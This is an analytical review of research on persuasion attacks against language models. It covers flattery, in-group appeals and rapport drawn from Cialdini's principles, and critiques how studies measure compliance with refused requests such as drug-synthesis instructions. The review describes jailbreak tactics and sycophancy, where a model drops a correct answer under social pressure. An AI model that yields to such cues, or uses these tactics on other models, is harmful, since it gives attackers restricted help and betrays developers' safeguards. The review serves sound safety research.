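# Rapport, flattery and in-group appeals as persuasion attacks on language models

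## What is a persuasion attack on a language model?

A persuasion attack is an attempt to use ordinary language and social influence to get help that a language model's developers trained it to withhold. The attacker might use praise, friendliness or a claim to belong to the same group. Psychologists have studied these tactics between people since at least the 1960s, and researchers have more recently begun to test them on chatbots.

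*Call Me A Jerk*, a study from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested how GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, responded when users asked it to insult them. In 1,000 conversations, the request followed a remark about how impressive humans are compared with other animals, and the model complied in 28% of them. In another 1,000, the remark praised the model as impressive compared with other language models, and it complied in 50%. A requested insult does no harm, so this is a safe way to observe a model being persuaded to do something it usually refuses.

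### How a chat model comes to refuse

To build a chat model, developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of human text. The trained network can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it might well continue with more questions. In the next stage, called instruction tuning, developers train the network on many instructions paired with good responses, and it learns to respond to instructions in a similar way.

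The next stage is preference training. People, or another model in their place, compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best one, and training shifts the network towards the kind of answer they pick. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the chat model to score well with it. Another version, direct preference optimisation, trains the chat model on the pairs of answers without a separate model. Raters tend to reward polite, cooperative answers, which is one reason to suspect that this stage makes models easier to sway.

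Developers usually train a model to refuse during the instruction and preference stages. They add harmful requests paired with refusals to the instruction examples, and they favour the answer that declines in the preference comparisons. They also have to include harmless requests that sound alarming, or the model will over-refuse, declining requests it should answer.

A refusal, then, is a piece of text like any other answer. The network may well still contain the information it learned from the original text. Refusal training changes how likely a prompt is to lead to an answer that uses that information. Chat systems also choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and help the next. The insult case therefore needs a thousand conversations, and its result is a percentage. Every word of the prompt affects the prediction, so even a compliment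 unrelated to the request can change the odds of a refusal.

Many products also use separate programs to screen the model's inputs and outputs. A persuasion attack targets the model's own refusal, so even if it succeeds, these filters may still block the answer.

### Jailbreaks with and without technique

Researchers call an input a jailbreak if it gets a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are technical, such as optimised strings and cipher attacks. To make an optimised string, the attacker runs a program that searches for characters that make a helpful answer more likely when added to a harmful request. The string often reads as gibberish, and many such searches need access to the model's internal workings. A cipher attack disguises the request with a code, deliberate misspellings or words broken into fragments. It works when the model learned enough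 from the text it was first trained on to decode the request, but its refusal training included nothing like it.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. It draws on earlier classifications and on 1,364 conversations in which 48 participants from a master's course in Rome attacked an Italian and English model. One family is persuasion. The other six are encoding and obfuscation, role play and fiction, claims to special privileges, overloading the model with distracting material, setting its goals against each other, and data poisoning.

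A jailbreak isn't a persuasion attack just because it uses plain language. Someone who uses another kind of jailbreak, such as claiming to be a system administrator or wrapping the request in a short story, may also write in ordinary sentences. In practice, the kinds of jailbreak also overlap. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested family ties by placing the model in an imagined scene where a relative asks the question, which combines fiction with an in-group appeal. Their comparison prompt kept the scene but had a stranger ask, so both prompts included the fiction.

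Persuasion deserves separate study partly because it takes no technical skill. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* argues that this opens misuse to many more people than technical experts. Persuasion is probably also harder to screen for than a string of gibberish, because many people with innocent questions are nice to chatbots.

### Seven principles of influence

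Most experiments on persuading models borrow their list of tactics from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is also a co-author of both Wharton studies. His book *Influence* sets out seven principles:

- Authority: people defer to experts and officials.
- Commitment: someone who has agreed to a small request tends to agree to a related larger one.
- Liking: people say yes more readily to those who praise them, resemble them or are pleasant to them.
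- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a favour.
- Scarcity: people want something more when it is rare or about to run out.
- Social proof: people judge what is appropriate by what others like them do.
- Unity: people say yes more readily to those who share an identity with them, such as family or nation.

*The New Revision of Influence*, a page on Cialdini's own site, Influence At Work, lists unity as a new principle in the current edition. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, reviewed the earlier version with six principles and found it a poor fit for techniques that work through emotion. Dolinski also notes that researchers still disagree about why particular techniques succeed, so it is often debatable which principle a technique belongs to. The same caution applies to experiments on models, where a "liking" prompt reflects one research team's idea of how liking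 appears in writing.

Dolinski describes a good human example of persuasion through liking, an experiment that Jerry Burger and colleagues published in 2004. Women came to the laboratory for what they believed was a study of personality and star signs. Each sat with a woman from the research team who posed as another participant and, in half the cases, gave the same date of birth. On the way out, this woman asked the participant to review an eight-page essay. Just over 34% agreed when the birthdays differed, and over 62% when they matched.

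A follow-up replaced birthdays with fingerprints. The vast majority of participants agreed to the favour when they heard that they shared a type found in only 2% of people. About half agreed when they heard that 80% of people have the type, which was not significantly more than in a group that heard nothing about fingerprint types. Even a trivial similarity, it seems, can increase compliance if it is unusual. A rare shared trait could also count as a very small in-group, so the distinction between liking and unity is already unclear in humans.

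Some of the evidence for unity comes from a staged accident. In *Identity and Emergency Intervention* (2005), Levine, Prosser and colleagues recruited Manchester United supporters at Lancaster University, had them fill in questionnaires about their team, and then sent them to another building. On the way, a jogger slipped, fell and clutched his ankle. Of those who noticed, 12 of 13 helped when he wore a Manchester United shirt, 4 of 12 helped when he wore a plain shirt, and 3 of 10 helped when he wore the shirt of Liverpool, United's great rival.

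The researchers then repeated the accident with new participants, whose questionnaires asked about being a football fan in general. This time 8 of 10 helped the man in the Manchester United shirt, 7 of 10 helped the man in the Liverpool shirt and 2 of 9 helped the man in the plain shirt. A few questions beforehand had been enough to widen the group. However, the samples were small. The jogger also never asked for anything, so the experiments tested whom people favour and are only indirectly about persuasion.

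A 1994 study by Kelly Aune and Michael Basil comes closer to an actual request. A collector on a university campus asked students to give to charity, and 5 of 51 did. When she first asked whether they studied there and mentioned that she did too, 24 of 51 gave. Dolinski noticed that the second group had not only heard an appeal to shared identity but had also had a conversation. With two colleagues, Dolinski approached 400 students in eight groups of 50, varying the appeal to shared identity separately from the form of the approach. After a short dialogue, 31% gave money, compared with 11% after a monologue. Within the monologue groups, appealing to shared identity did not significantly increase giving (12% and 16% gave, compared with 8% in the baseline group). At least some of the apparent effect of shared identity in the 1994 study may therefore have come from the conversation.

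### Flattery, in-group appeals and rapport

Flattery is the simplest case. It uses praise to appeal to liking, and it fits into a single message. An in-group appeal draws on unity by invoking a group that the asker claims to share with the model. The asker might describe the model as family or pose as a fellow AI. The model generally has no way to check the claim.

Rapport, the friendliness and trust built up over several turns of a conversation, is harder to classify because it involves both liking and commitment. The pleasantness of the conversation falls under liking. The other party also answers questions and grants small favours along the way, which falls under commitment.

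Commitment alone has a strong effect on compliance, at least among people. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* reports that in Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's 1966 field experiment, about 17% of Californian homeowners agreed to display a large road-safety sign when asked without an earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small sign two weeks before. Compliments can have a similar effect. Macmillan's *The effect of self-perception processes on compliance* summarises a 2003 study by Burger and Caldwell in which people were more willing to donate time after agreeing to something smaller, and also after being told they were thoughtful and caring.

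Commitment has a fairly concrete counterpart in a chat model. The earlier turns, including the model's own answers, remain in the text from which it predicts the next answer. After a run of helpful replies on a subject, another helpful reply is a natural continuation, even if nobody has been friendly. Suppose an experiment finds that ten friendly turns make a harmful answer more likely. Those turns added warmth, but also a record of cooperation and length. To isolate the effect of warmth, the researchers would need an equally long conversation with the same harmless questions in a neutral tone. To isolate the effect of the record of cooperation, they would need one that is just as warm but never touches on the subject. Classifications of jailbreaks don't always separate warmth from cooperation. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, put praise and references to past cooperation in the same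 subcategory.

### Giving way on a fact and giving way on a refusal

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of its own judgment. In a typical case, the model gives a correct answer, the user objects without offering evidence, and the model apologises and adopts the user's mistake. A successful persuasion attack resembles sycophancy because in both cases the model yields to a social signal that is irrelevant to the question.

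Giving way on a fact differs from giving way on a refusal, however. When a model gives way on a fact, its answer gets worse, and anyone who knows the right answer can see that. A model that gives way on a refusal may still answer accurately, but it abandons a rule about whom to help with what. Dropping a refusal is also sometimes right, because a user who explains a harmless purpose may have given the model a good reason to answer. A model that ignored all such explanations would refuse too many harmless requests.

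In principle, a model can have either weakness without the other. Developers can train refusals on a separate set of examples, so a model might flatter every opinion its users hold and still decline every dangerous request. Researchers have to measure whether sycophantic models are also the ones that give in to persuasion attacks.

### How researchers measure the effect

The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the model gives help that it should have refused. The 28% and 50% in the insult case are compliance rates. Many jailbreak studies instead report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, often counted over several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A tactic that works one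 time in ten therefore succeeds on about 65% of requests if the attacker gets ten tries at each. The same tactic can have a 10% compliance rate and a 65% attack success rate, so comparing the two figures directly would be a mistake.

Researchers need a matched control to measure what the social cue contributed, because neither number shows this. A matched control is a prompt of similar length, tone and context that lacks only the cue under test. In the insult case, the control is the remark about humans and animals, which is just as admiring but does not praise the model. The effect of the praise is the difference between the two rates, about 21 percentage points.

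The measured effect of a persuasion tactic depends heavily on the control prompt it is compared with. In their 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues wrote a separate control for each of the seven principles. All the controls asked for the same insult, yet compliance with them ranged from 2% to 90%. Wording meant to be neutral could evidently change compliance more than most of the persuasion tactics did. Effects are also harder to measure when the model complies with nearly every control request, since a tactic can't raise compliance much further, or with none, since a small effect may go undetected.

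Studies with tens of thousands of conversations usually use another language model to judge whether each answer counts as compliance. In the 2025 study, a model graded each response yes or no, after the researchers had checked a smaller sample by hand. It judged whether the response supplied what the user had asked for, but was not instructed to check whether the information was correct. Newer models often hedge by naming some ingredients of an answer while leaving out the details that would make it usable, so Meincke and colleagues used three grades in their 2026 study: none, partial and full. The grading model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of two people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is decent, but it leaves room for error on individual answers.

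## Do persuasive rewrites of a refused request succeed?

In the first large experiments on persuasion attacks, researchers took harmful requests that chat models refuse and had another model rewrite each one in a persuasive style. They then sent the rewrites to the model under test and counted how many requests led to a harmful answer. The success rates were high, but interpreting them requires knowing how many attempts each request got and what the rewriting changed besides the style.

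### Forty techniques and up to 400 attempts

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They first compiled a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and grouped them into 15 broader strategies. Zeng and colleagues gave the number as 13 in their January 2024 preprint, and Giarrusso and colleagues repeat that figure, but the preprint's table lists 15. Researchers still use the taxonomy. For example, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, a 2026 paper on models trained to persuade, adapts it to label the tactics those models use.

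The taxonomy lists flattery as "complimenting", under a relationship-based strategy that also includes alliance building, shared values, relationship leverage and loyalty appeals. This strategy therefore covers both liking and unity, which Cialdini treats as separate principles. Some labels also differ in meaning from Cialdini's. Reciprocity, for example, means adapting to the other party's way of speaking, not returning a favour.

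GPT-4 sometimes refused to rewrite harmful requests or made them harmless, so the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 120 example rewrites, three per technique, all of the same harmful request. For each technique, the fine-tuned model wrote 20 versions of each of 42 new requests, for a total of 33,600 prompts. The requests covered 14 kinds of misuse listed in OpenAI's usage policy. Three annotators checked a sample of 240 rewrites and found that about 93% used the intended technique.

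The team sent these prompts to an ordinary version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests, but some rewrites succeeded in all 14 categories. Logical appeal and authority endorsement did best, with success rates above 60% in some categories. Complimenting and the other relationship-based techniques all ranked below these two, and threats did poorly.

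Later researchers mostly reused the strongest techniques. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced a widely used method for grading jailbreaks, tests five of the persuasion techniques: authority, evidence, expert endorsement, logic and misrepresentation. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) uses only logical appeal, on the grounds that it had the highest success rate. Neither paper tests flattery or in-group appeals.

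The best-known number from Zeng and colleagues, a success rate above 92%, comes from a second experiment. They trained a new rewriter on 230 rewrites that had worked in the first one, then used it on 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. For each request, they tried the 40 techniques in turn, each in a fresh conversation, and stopped if one succeeded. Each pass through the techniques counted as one trial, and each request could have ten trials, so a request counted as a failure only after 400 failed attempts.

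Within ten trials, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests with Llama 2 (the small, 7-billion-parameter chat version), 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with GPT-4. Within three trials, or up to 120 attempts, it succeeded on 68%, 86% and 88% respectively. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, partly because the attack succeeded sooner on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. After three trials, however, those two models differed by only one request out of 50.

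A 92% success rate within ten trials doesn't mean that a typical persuasive message usually works. If all 400 attempts had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 0.63% would be enough to reach 92%, since $1-(1-0.0063)^{400} \approx 0.92$. The actual attempts varied, and some techniques probably did much better than that.

The team compared their method with other attacks, but not with the plain request repeated hundreds of times. The most useful comparison is with PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly revises the request. With a similar number of queries, PAIR succeeded on 30% of requests with Llama 2, 42% with GPT-3.5 and 54% with GPT-4, well below the persuasive rewrites. This suggests that the number of attempts doesn't fully explain the rewrites' success. However, the persuasive rewriter had an advantage because it had trained on 230 successful attacks.

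### Why did the Claude models resist?

By contrast, Zeng and colleagues had no successes within three trials on Anthropic's Claude Instant 1 or Claude 2. PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests with each model.

The researchers suggest that Anthropic's models may have been more robust because their preference training used feedback from AI models as well as people, but they didn't test this. The attack may also have suited OpenAI's models better, since the 230 examples used to train the rewriter had all worked on GPT-3.5. That can't fully explain the result, because the rewrites also worked on Meta's Llama 2.

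A model that resists persuasion can evidently still be jailbroken with fiction, as Claude 2 was. In 3,850 attempts with handwritten prompts that set up an imaginary scene, 376 succeeded on Claude 2 and 16 on Claude Instant 1. All of these models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the same rewrites would work on current ones.

### One rewrite for each of Cialdini's principles

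In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing liking and unity separately. They had WizardLM-Uncensored, a model without the usual refusals, rewrite each of the 520 requests in AdvBench seven times, once for each of Cialdini's principles. They then sent the original requests and the rewrites to six openly available models.

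The plain request had one attempt, while the persuasive condition counted as a success if any of the seven rewrites produced a harmful answer. The table gives both rates and the improvement the paper reports. Its last column gives the plain rate adjusted by the formula for repeated attempts.

| Model | Plain request, one attempt | Any of seven rewrites | Reported gain | Seven independent plain attempts |
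|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 72.9% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 94.4% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 56.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 93.0% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 67.6% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 97.4% | 5.3% |

The reported gains, which run from 56% to 97%, are easy to misread because they give the increase in success rate as a share of the higher rate, not the starting rate. On Phi-4, the success rate rose from 0.8% to 29.4%. This is a 38-fold rise, or about 29 percentage points, but it is reported as a gain of 97%. Vicuna had the largest increase of the six models, at 52 points, but its reported gain is smaller than Phi-4's because it started from a higher rate. The difference in percentage points is more useful for comparing models, but it still compares seven attempts with one.

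### How much could seven attempts achieve without persuasion?

With a plain success rate of $p$, seven independent attempts at the plain request would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^7.$$

For Vicuna, the probability $p$ that a single attempt succeeds is 0.194. All seven attempts fail with probability $0.806^7$, or about 22%, so at least one succeeds about 78% of the time. That is higher than the persuasive rewrites' 71.7%. The same is true of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison doesn't establish that persuasion helped for these three models.

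On Phi-4, by contrast, the rewrites succeeded far more often than the calculation predicts. With a success probability $p$ of about 0.008 per attempt, at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed only about 5% of the time. The rewrites also exceeded the calculated rate on Llama 2 and Gemma 3.

The calculated rates are upper limits because they assume that retries are independent and that every request has the same chance of success. But a model may answer some harmful requests nearly every time and refuse others nearly every time. Retrying adds little for the first group, since those requests have usually succeeded already, and rarely helps with the second.

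For example, if 30% of requests each had a 65% chance of getting an answer and the rest had none, the average success rate on one attempt would be 19.5%, almost the same as Vicuna's. After seven attempts, nearly all of the vulnerable requests would have succeeded, but the overall rate would be about 30%, rather than the 78% expected if every request had the same 19.5% chance. If the model always gave the same response to the same request, retries would add nothing.

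If request $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of succeeding on each plain attempt, the expected success rate after seven attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^7$ across all requests. Because this function rises quickly and then flattens out, that average is never higher than the formula's value at the average $p_i$. Depending on how vulnerability varies between requests, Vicuna's success rate with seven plain attempts could be anywhere from about 19% to 78%, so the observed 71.7% might reflect a large effect of the rewrites or none.

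For Phi-4, repeating the plain request is very unlikely to explain the 29.4% success rate. The plain request succeeded in only 4 of 520 attempts (0.77%), so chance could have made that rate unusually low. But even if the true rate were 2%, near the top of a 95% confidence interval, at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed only about 13% of the time.

Even if the seven persuasive rewrites succeeded more often than repeating the original request, that wouldn't prove that persuasion made the difference, because the rewrites also vary the wording. Meincke and colleagues' supposedly neutral prompts varied enormously in how often they got an insult, as the previous section described. A fairer comparison would have WizardLM-Uncensored write seven neutral versions of each request, similar in length and detail to the persuasive ones, and count success in the same way.

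Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also tested the logical appeal from Zeng and colleagues on its own. It beat the best of their own seven rewrites on four of the six models, including Phi-4, where it succeeded on 39.2% of requests. On Vicuna and Llama 3 it came within four percentage points. The paper mentions no repeated attempts for logical appeal. If each request had only one attempt, rewriting can clearly have a large effect without the counting rule. The comparison also suggests that liking and unity add little to what a plausible argument already achieves.

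### What happens with one attempt each?

In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 300 harmful requests with six of the techniques from Zeng and colleagues, then translated the rewrites into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They avoided the counting problem by trying each translated rewrite once and reporting an average over all of them.

Compared with plain requests, the persuasive versions raised the attack success rate by an average of 39.1 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 31.6 points on Gemma 3 4B. The increase was only 11 points on Llama 3.1 8B, but that model already answered many of the plain requests in these languages, so its rate had less room to rise. Extra attempts for the persuasive versions can't explain these increases.

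The rates depend somewhat on the grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers. In a sample of 400, it labeled 73% as successful jailbreaks, while human annotators labeled 67%. That difference is small compared with the increases on Qwen and Gemma.

Authority endorsement was the most effective technique across the five main models, at 70.5%, followed by logical appeal at 69.1% and misrepresentation at 67.6%. Confirmation bias, which presents the request as something the model presumably already believes, came last at 57.3%. In English, misrepresentation did best. Mondal and colleagues provide good evidence that rewriting a request can make a model more likely to answer it. However, they didn't test flattery, rapport or shared identity, so their results don't show how much any of those contributes.

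### Where do liking and unity rank?

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also scored each of Cialdini's principles separately to rank them. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much harmful information it provided, and they averaged the scores for each principle. Each principle had one rewrite per request, so this ranking doesn't have the best-of-seven problem.

| Model | Principles from strongest to weakest | Unity | Liking |
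|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna | Scarcity, social proof, authority, unity, liking, commitment, reciprocity | 4th | 5th |
| Llama 2 | Scarcity, social proof, authority, unity, commitment, liking, reciprocity | 4th | 6th |
| Llama 3 | Scarcity, social proof, unity, liking, reciprocity, commitment, authority | 3rd | 4th |
| Gemma 3 | Authority, social proof, scarcity, unity, liking, commitment, reciprocity | 4th | 5th |
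| DeepSeek-R1 | Unity, authority, scarcity, social proof, liking, commitment, reciprocity | 1st | 5th |
| Phi-4 | Authority, unity, liking, social proof, commitment, scarcity, reciprocity | 2nd | 3rd |

Liking ranked fifth or sixth on four of the six models and reached third only on Phi-4. Unity ranked between first (on DeepSeek-R1) and fourth, and above liking on every model. Authority's rank varied more, from first on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 to last on Llama 3. The researchers call each model's ordering its "persuasive fingerprint". In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that the tactics that finally got past a refusal differed between models.

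These places are weak evidence of real differences between the principles, because a ranking doesn't show how large the gap between first and second is. On Llama 2, persuasive rewrites scored only 0.072 on average, which leaves little room for meaningful differences between the top and bottom principles. The ranking also has no margins of error, so some of the order could be noise.

The study's two measures of attack success don't always agree. On plain requests, Llama 3 had a success rate of 20% but a mean score for harmful information of 0.019. Even if the successful answers accounted for the entire score, they would have averaged less than 0.1 out of 1. Gemma 3 had the opposite pattern, with a success rate of 2.1% and a mean score of 0.095, so some answers that counted as failures must have received substantial scores. A different way of grading could well change the fingerprints.

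Liking may also have ranked low because the rewrites used it poorly, rather than because the principle itself is weak. One model wrote all the rewrites, and it may have been better at writing about scarcity than at paying a convincing compliment. Zeng and colleagues had people check whether their rewriter used each technique correctly, but Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report no similar check.

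### What else changes when a request becomes persuasive?

Persuasive rewrites usually change more than the social cue, which is the deeper problem with studies that use them. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues illustrate unity, an appeal to shared identity, with a request for a tool to get around government censorship. The rewrite invites the model to join a common struggle, but it also says that the tool will protect freedom and privacy. A model that becomes more willing to help may be responding to that purpose rather than to the appeal to shared identity.

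A loyalty appeal from Zeng and colleagues has an even clearer confound. The plain version is a request for a joke based on an ethnic stereotype. The rewrite refers to past conversations and values that the user and model supposedly share, but it also changes the task to analysing offensive jokes and rewriting them without the prejudice. GPT-3.5 answered with both offensive jokes and harmless alternatives. This result can't show whether the appeal to loyalty mattered, because the new task was also easier to justify.

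The strongest techniques have the same problem. Several of the successful logical appeals the team published claim an educational or protective purpose. That purpose matters to whether a model should help, although an attacker can easily lie about it. A prompt that works for this reason may have little in common with flattery, which gives the model no reason to think the request is safe.

Rewriting can also soften the request. If the grader compares the answer with the softer version, a fairly harmless reply could look like a successful attack. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by judging answers against the original request. The formula that Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues give for ranking the principles uses the rewritten request instead, so a principle could rank higher because of how its rewrites changed the request.

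A developer who wants to stop a model from giving harmful instructions has to worry about any wording that gets them, whether it works through social influence, a false excuse or a change in emphasis. A study that tests persuasive rewrites of refused requests is useful for that purpose, especially if it gives the plain and persuasive versions the same number of attempts and checks that the answers would satisfy the original request.

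Rewriting a refused request is much less useful for measuring the effect of a compliment, and a single rewritten message can't properly test rapport. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that techniques such as starting with a small request depend on earlier conversation, which their experiments didn't include. To isolate the effect of flattery or an in-group appeal, researchers need to keep the harmful request word for word the same and compare the social cue with a matched control.

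## Do social cues raise compliance when everything else is held constant?

Persuasive rewrites change too much at once to show what a compliment or a claim of kinship does by itself. Two studies by Meincke and colleagues isolate these effects much better, because each pair of prompts kept the refused request word for word the same and changed only the text around it. Compliance rose by an average of 39 percentage points in their 2025 study of GPT-4o mini, and by 16 points in their 2026 study of three newer models. Some of their control prompts isolate the social cue well, but others leave room for simpler explanations.

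### An insult and a regulated drug

For the 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues wrote a treatment prompt with the social cue and a control prompt without it for each of Cialdini's seven principles. They wrote two versions of each pair, one to request an insult and one to request instructions for making a regulated drug. GPT-4o mini answered each of the 28 prompts in 1,000 conversations. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the treatment prompts.

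| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, treatment | Drug, control | Drug, treatment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |
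| Average | 28.1% | 67.4% | 38.5% | 76.5% |

All the evidence for liking in this table comes from the insult request, where praise raised compliance by 21 points. On the drug request, the control prompt already got an answer 99.9% of the time, so praise had no room to raise the rate. The 99.6% rate with praise is therefore not evidence that flattery doesn't work on drug requests.

Control compliance left room for an increase on both requests, and the unity prompt raised it by 44 points for the insult and 25 for the drug. In both the control and unity prompts, the user remarked that few people understand them. However, the unity prompt added that the model does understand them and feels like family. Telling the model that it understands someone is a compliment, so this condition mixes liking with unity.

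The unity control may also have made the model less likely than usual to insult anyone. A person who feels misunderstood and asks for an insult could be in distress, and in the published example, GPT-4o mini responded with concern. The commitment control contained only the request, and GPT-4o mini complied with it 18.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the unity control. The unity prompt raised compliance by about 28 points over this plain request, compared with 44 points over the unity control.

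On the drug request, the model answered the plain question 0.7% of the time and the liking control 99.9% of the time. Neither prompt included praise, the cue the experiment was meant to test. The control surrounded the question with friendly, harmless-sounding text, which was enough to raise compliance by 99 points.

Some controls contained a weak or reversed version of the cue. The social proof prompts gave the share of language models that had complied with similar requests as 92% in the treatment and 8% in the control. The authority prompts cited a famous AI developer in the treatment and someone who knew nothing about AI in the control. These pairs measure how much a strong endorsement raises compliance compared with a poor one, which could be more than it raises compliance compared with no endorsement.

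### Did the effect hold for other requests and a larger model?

The team repeated the experiment with three more insults and two more regulated drugs. In these 70,000 conversations, compliance rose by an average of 28.4 percentage points, from 22.2% to 50.6%, a smaller effect than before but still a large one. Commitment again raised compliance most reliably, but the ranking of the other principles varied between analyses.

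A pilot with GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family, showed a much weaker effect. It tested 49 combinations of seven requests and seven principles. The researchers excluded 12 in which the control prompt always succeeded and 10 in which neither prompt ever did. In the remaining 27, compliance rose from 23% with the control prompt to 33% with the persuasion prompt.

Excluding those 22 combinations makes sense if the question is whether a cue can move a model that is wavering. It overstates how much the cues changed GPT-4o's behaviour overall, because compliance rose in none of the excluded combinations. In 12 of them it had no room to rise, and in the other 10 the cues failed to raise it from zero. If all 22 count as no effect, the average across all 49 is

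$$10.4 \times \frac{27}{49} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

Nearly all of the effect came from requests for insults. In the regression, estimated compliance with these requests rose from about 1% in the control condition to 16% with the social cues, while compliance with drug requests rose only from about 67% to 69%. GPT-4o was evidently willing to answer many of the drug questions without the cues.

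### Three newer models and six regulated drugs

The 2026 study, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, left out the insults and tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three ran with reasoning enabled, so they wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

This time Meincke and colleagues chose the requests more systematically. They started from the US federal lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, grouped the substances by pharmacological category, and tested every candidate in a pilot without persuasion. They then drew one substance from each of six categories, excluding any that models always refused or always explained. This avoids the ceiling effect that compromised the liking result in 2025, but it limits the results to requests that models sometimes refuse and sometimes answer without persuasion.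 The same cues might not work on a more dangerous request that a model refuses every time.

Three models, six drugs, seven principles and two prompts per principle made 252 combinations. The team ran each one 500 times, for 126,000 conversations.

Another model graded each answer as no, partial or full compliance. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that human raters checked 70 conversations. Their grades correlated with the model's at 0.73, but the small sample makes this a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 0.8.

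The headline compliance rates count both partial and full answers, so some of the increase may come from answers too incomplete to use. Even a partial answer, though, is a weaker refusal than no answer.

| Principle | Control | Treatment | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
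| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Overall | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

Overall, the odds of compliance rose by a factor of about 1.93, from 0.55 to 1.05. Knowledge at Wharton incorrectly describes this increase as more than a doubling.

Every principle had the same number of conversations, so the overall effect is the simple average of the seven differences:

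$$\frac{10+36+7+7+9+19+22}{7} \approx 15.7.$$

Commitment raises that average considerably. The other six principles average about 12 points (74/6). Liking, at 7 points, is well below both averages.

All seven principles raised average compliance on all three models, and 19 of the 21 differences were statistically significant. But the same seven pairs of prompts were used on all three models, so these aren't 21 independent tests of the principles. A flaw in one pair that favoured the treatment prompt could have produced a positive result on every model.

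### Persuasive prompts often did worse than a plain question

In the 2026 study, compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof. None of the controls was meant to persuade the model, and all used the same models and drugs, so the 38-point spread must come mostly from the wording around the request. That spread is slightly larger than the effect of commitment and much larger than that of any other cue.

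In the commitment example that Meincke and colleagues published, the control is again the plain question. If the other commitment controls followed the same pattern, asking directly for drug instructions got at least a partial answer 47% of the time. The treatment prompts for unity did about as well (45%), but those for authority (35%), reciprocity (31%) and liking, which used flattery (26%), did worse.

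Praise raised compliance, even though the liking prompts got less compliance than the plain request. These prompts placed the request in a short scene and referred to earlier discussions of chemistry. Adding this context seems to have lowered compliance from 47% to 19%, and praise then raised it to 26%. A matched control, which keeps the context but leaves out the praise, isolates the effect of praise. Testing whether a whole message makes a model less safe also requires a comparison with the plain request.

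The plain request was less effective in 2025. It produced an insult 18.8% of the time and drug instructions 0.7% of the time, and every treatment prompt did better. It is hard to tell whether newer models are less likely to comply when a request includes unnecessary context or whether the researchers' new wording happened to lower compliance.

The fall in the average effect, from 39 points to 16, is hard to interpret. Meincke and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are more resistant and that the new requests were harder. But they also changed the prompts, the grading scale and the way they selected requests. They didn't run the same three models with reasoning switched off, so the study can't show how much reasoning itself helped, though it does show that reasoning didn't remove the effect.

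### How well do the controls isolate liking and unity?

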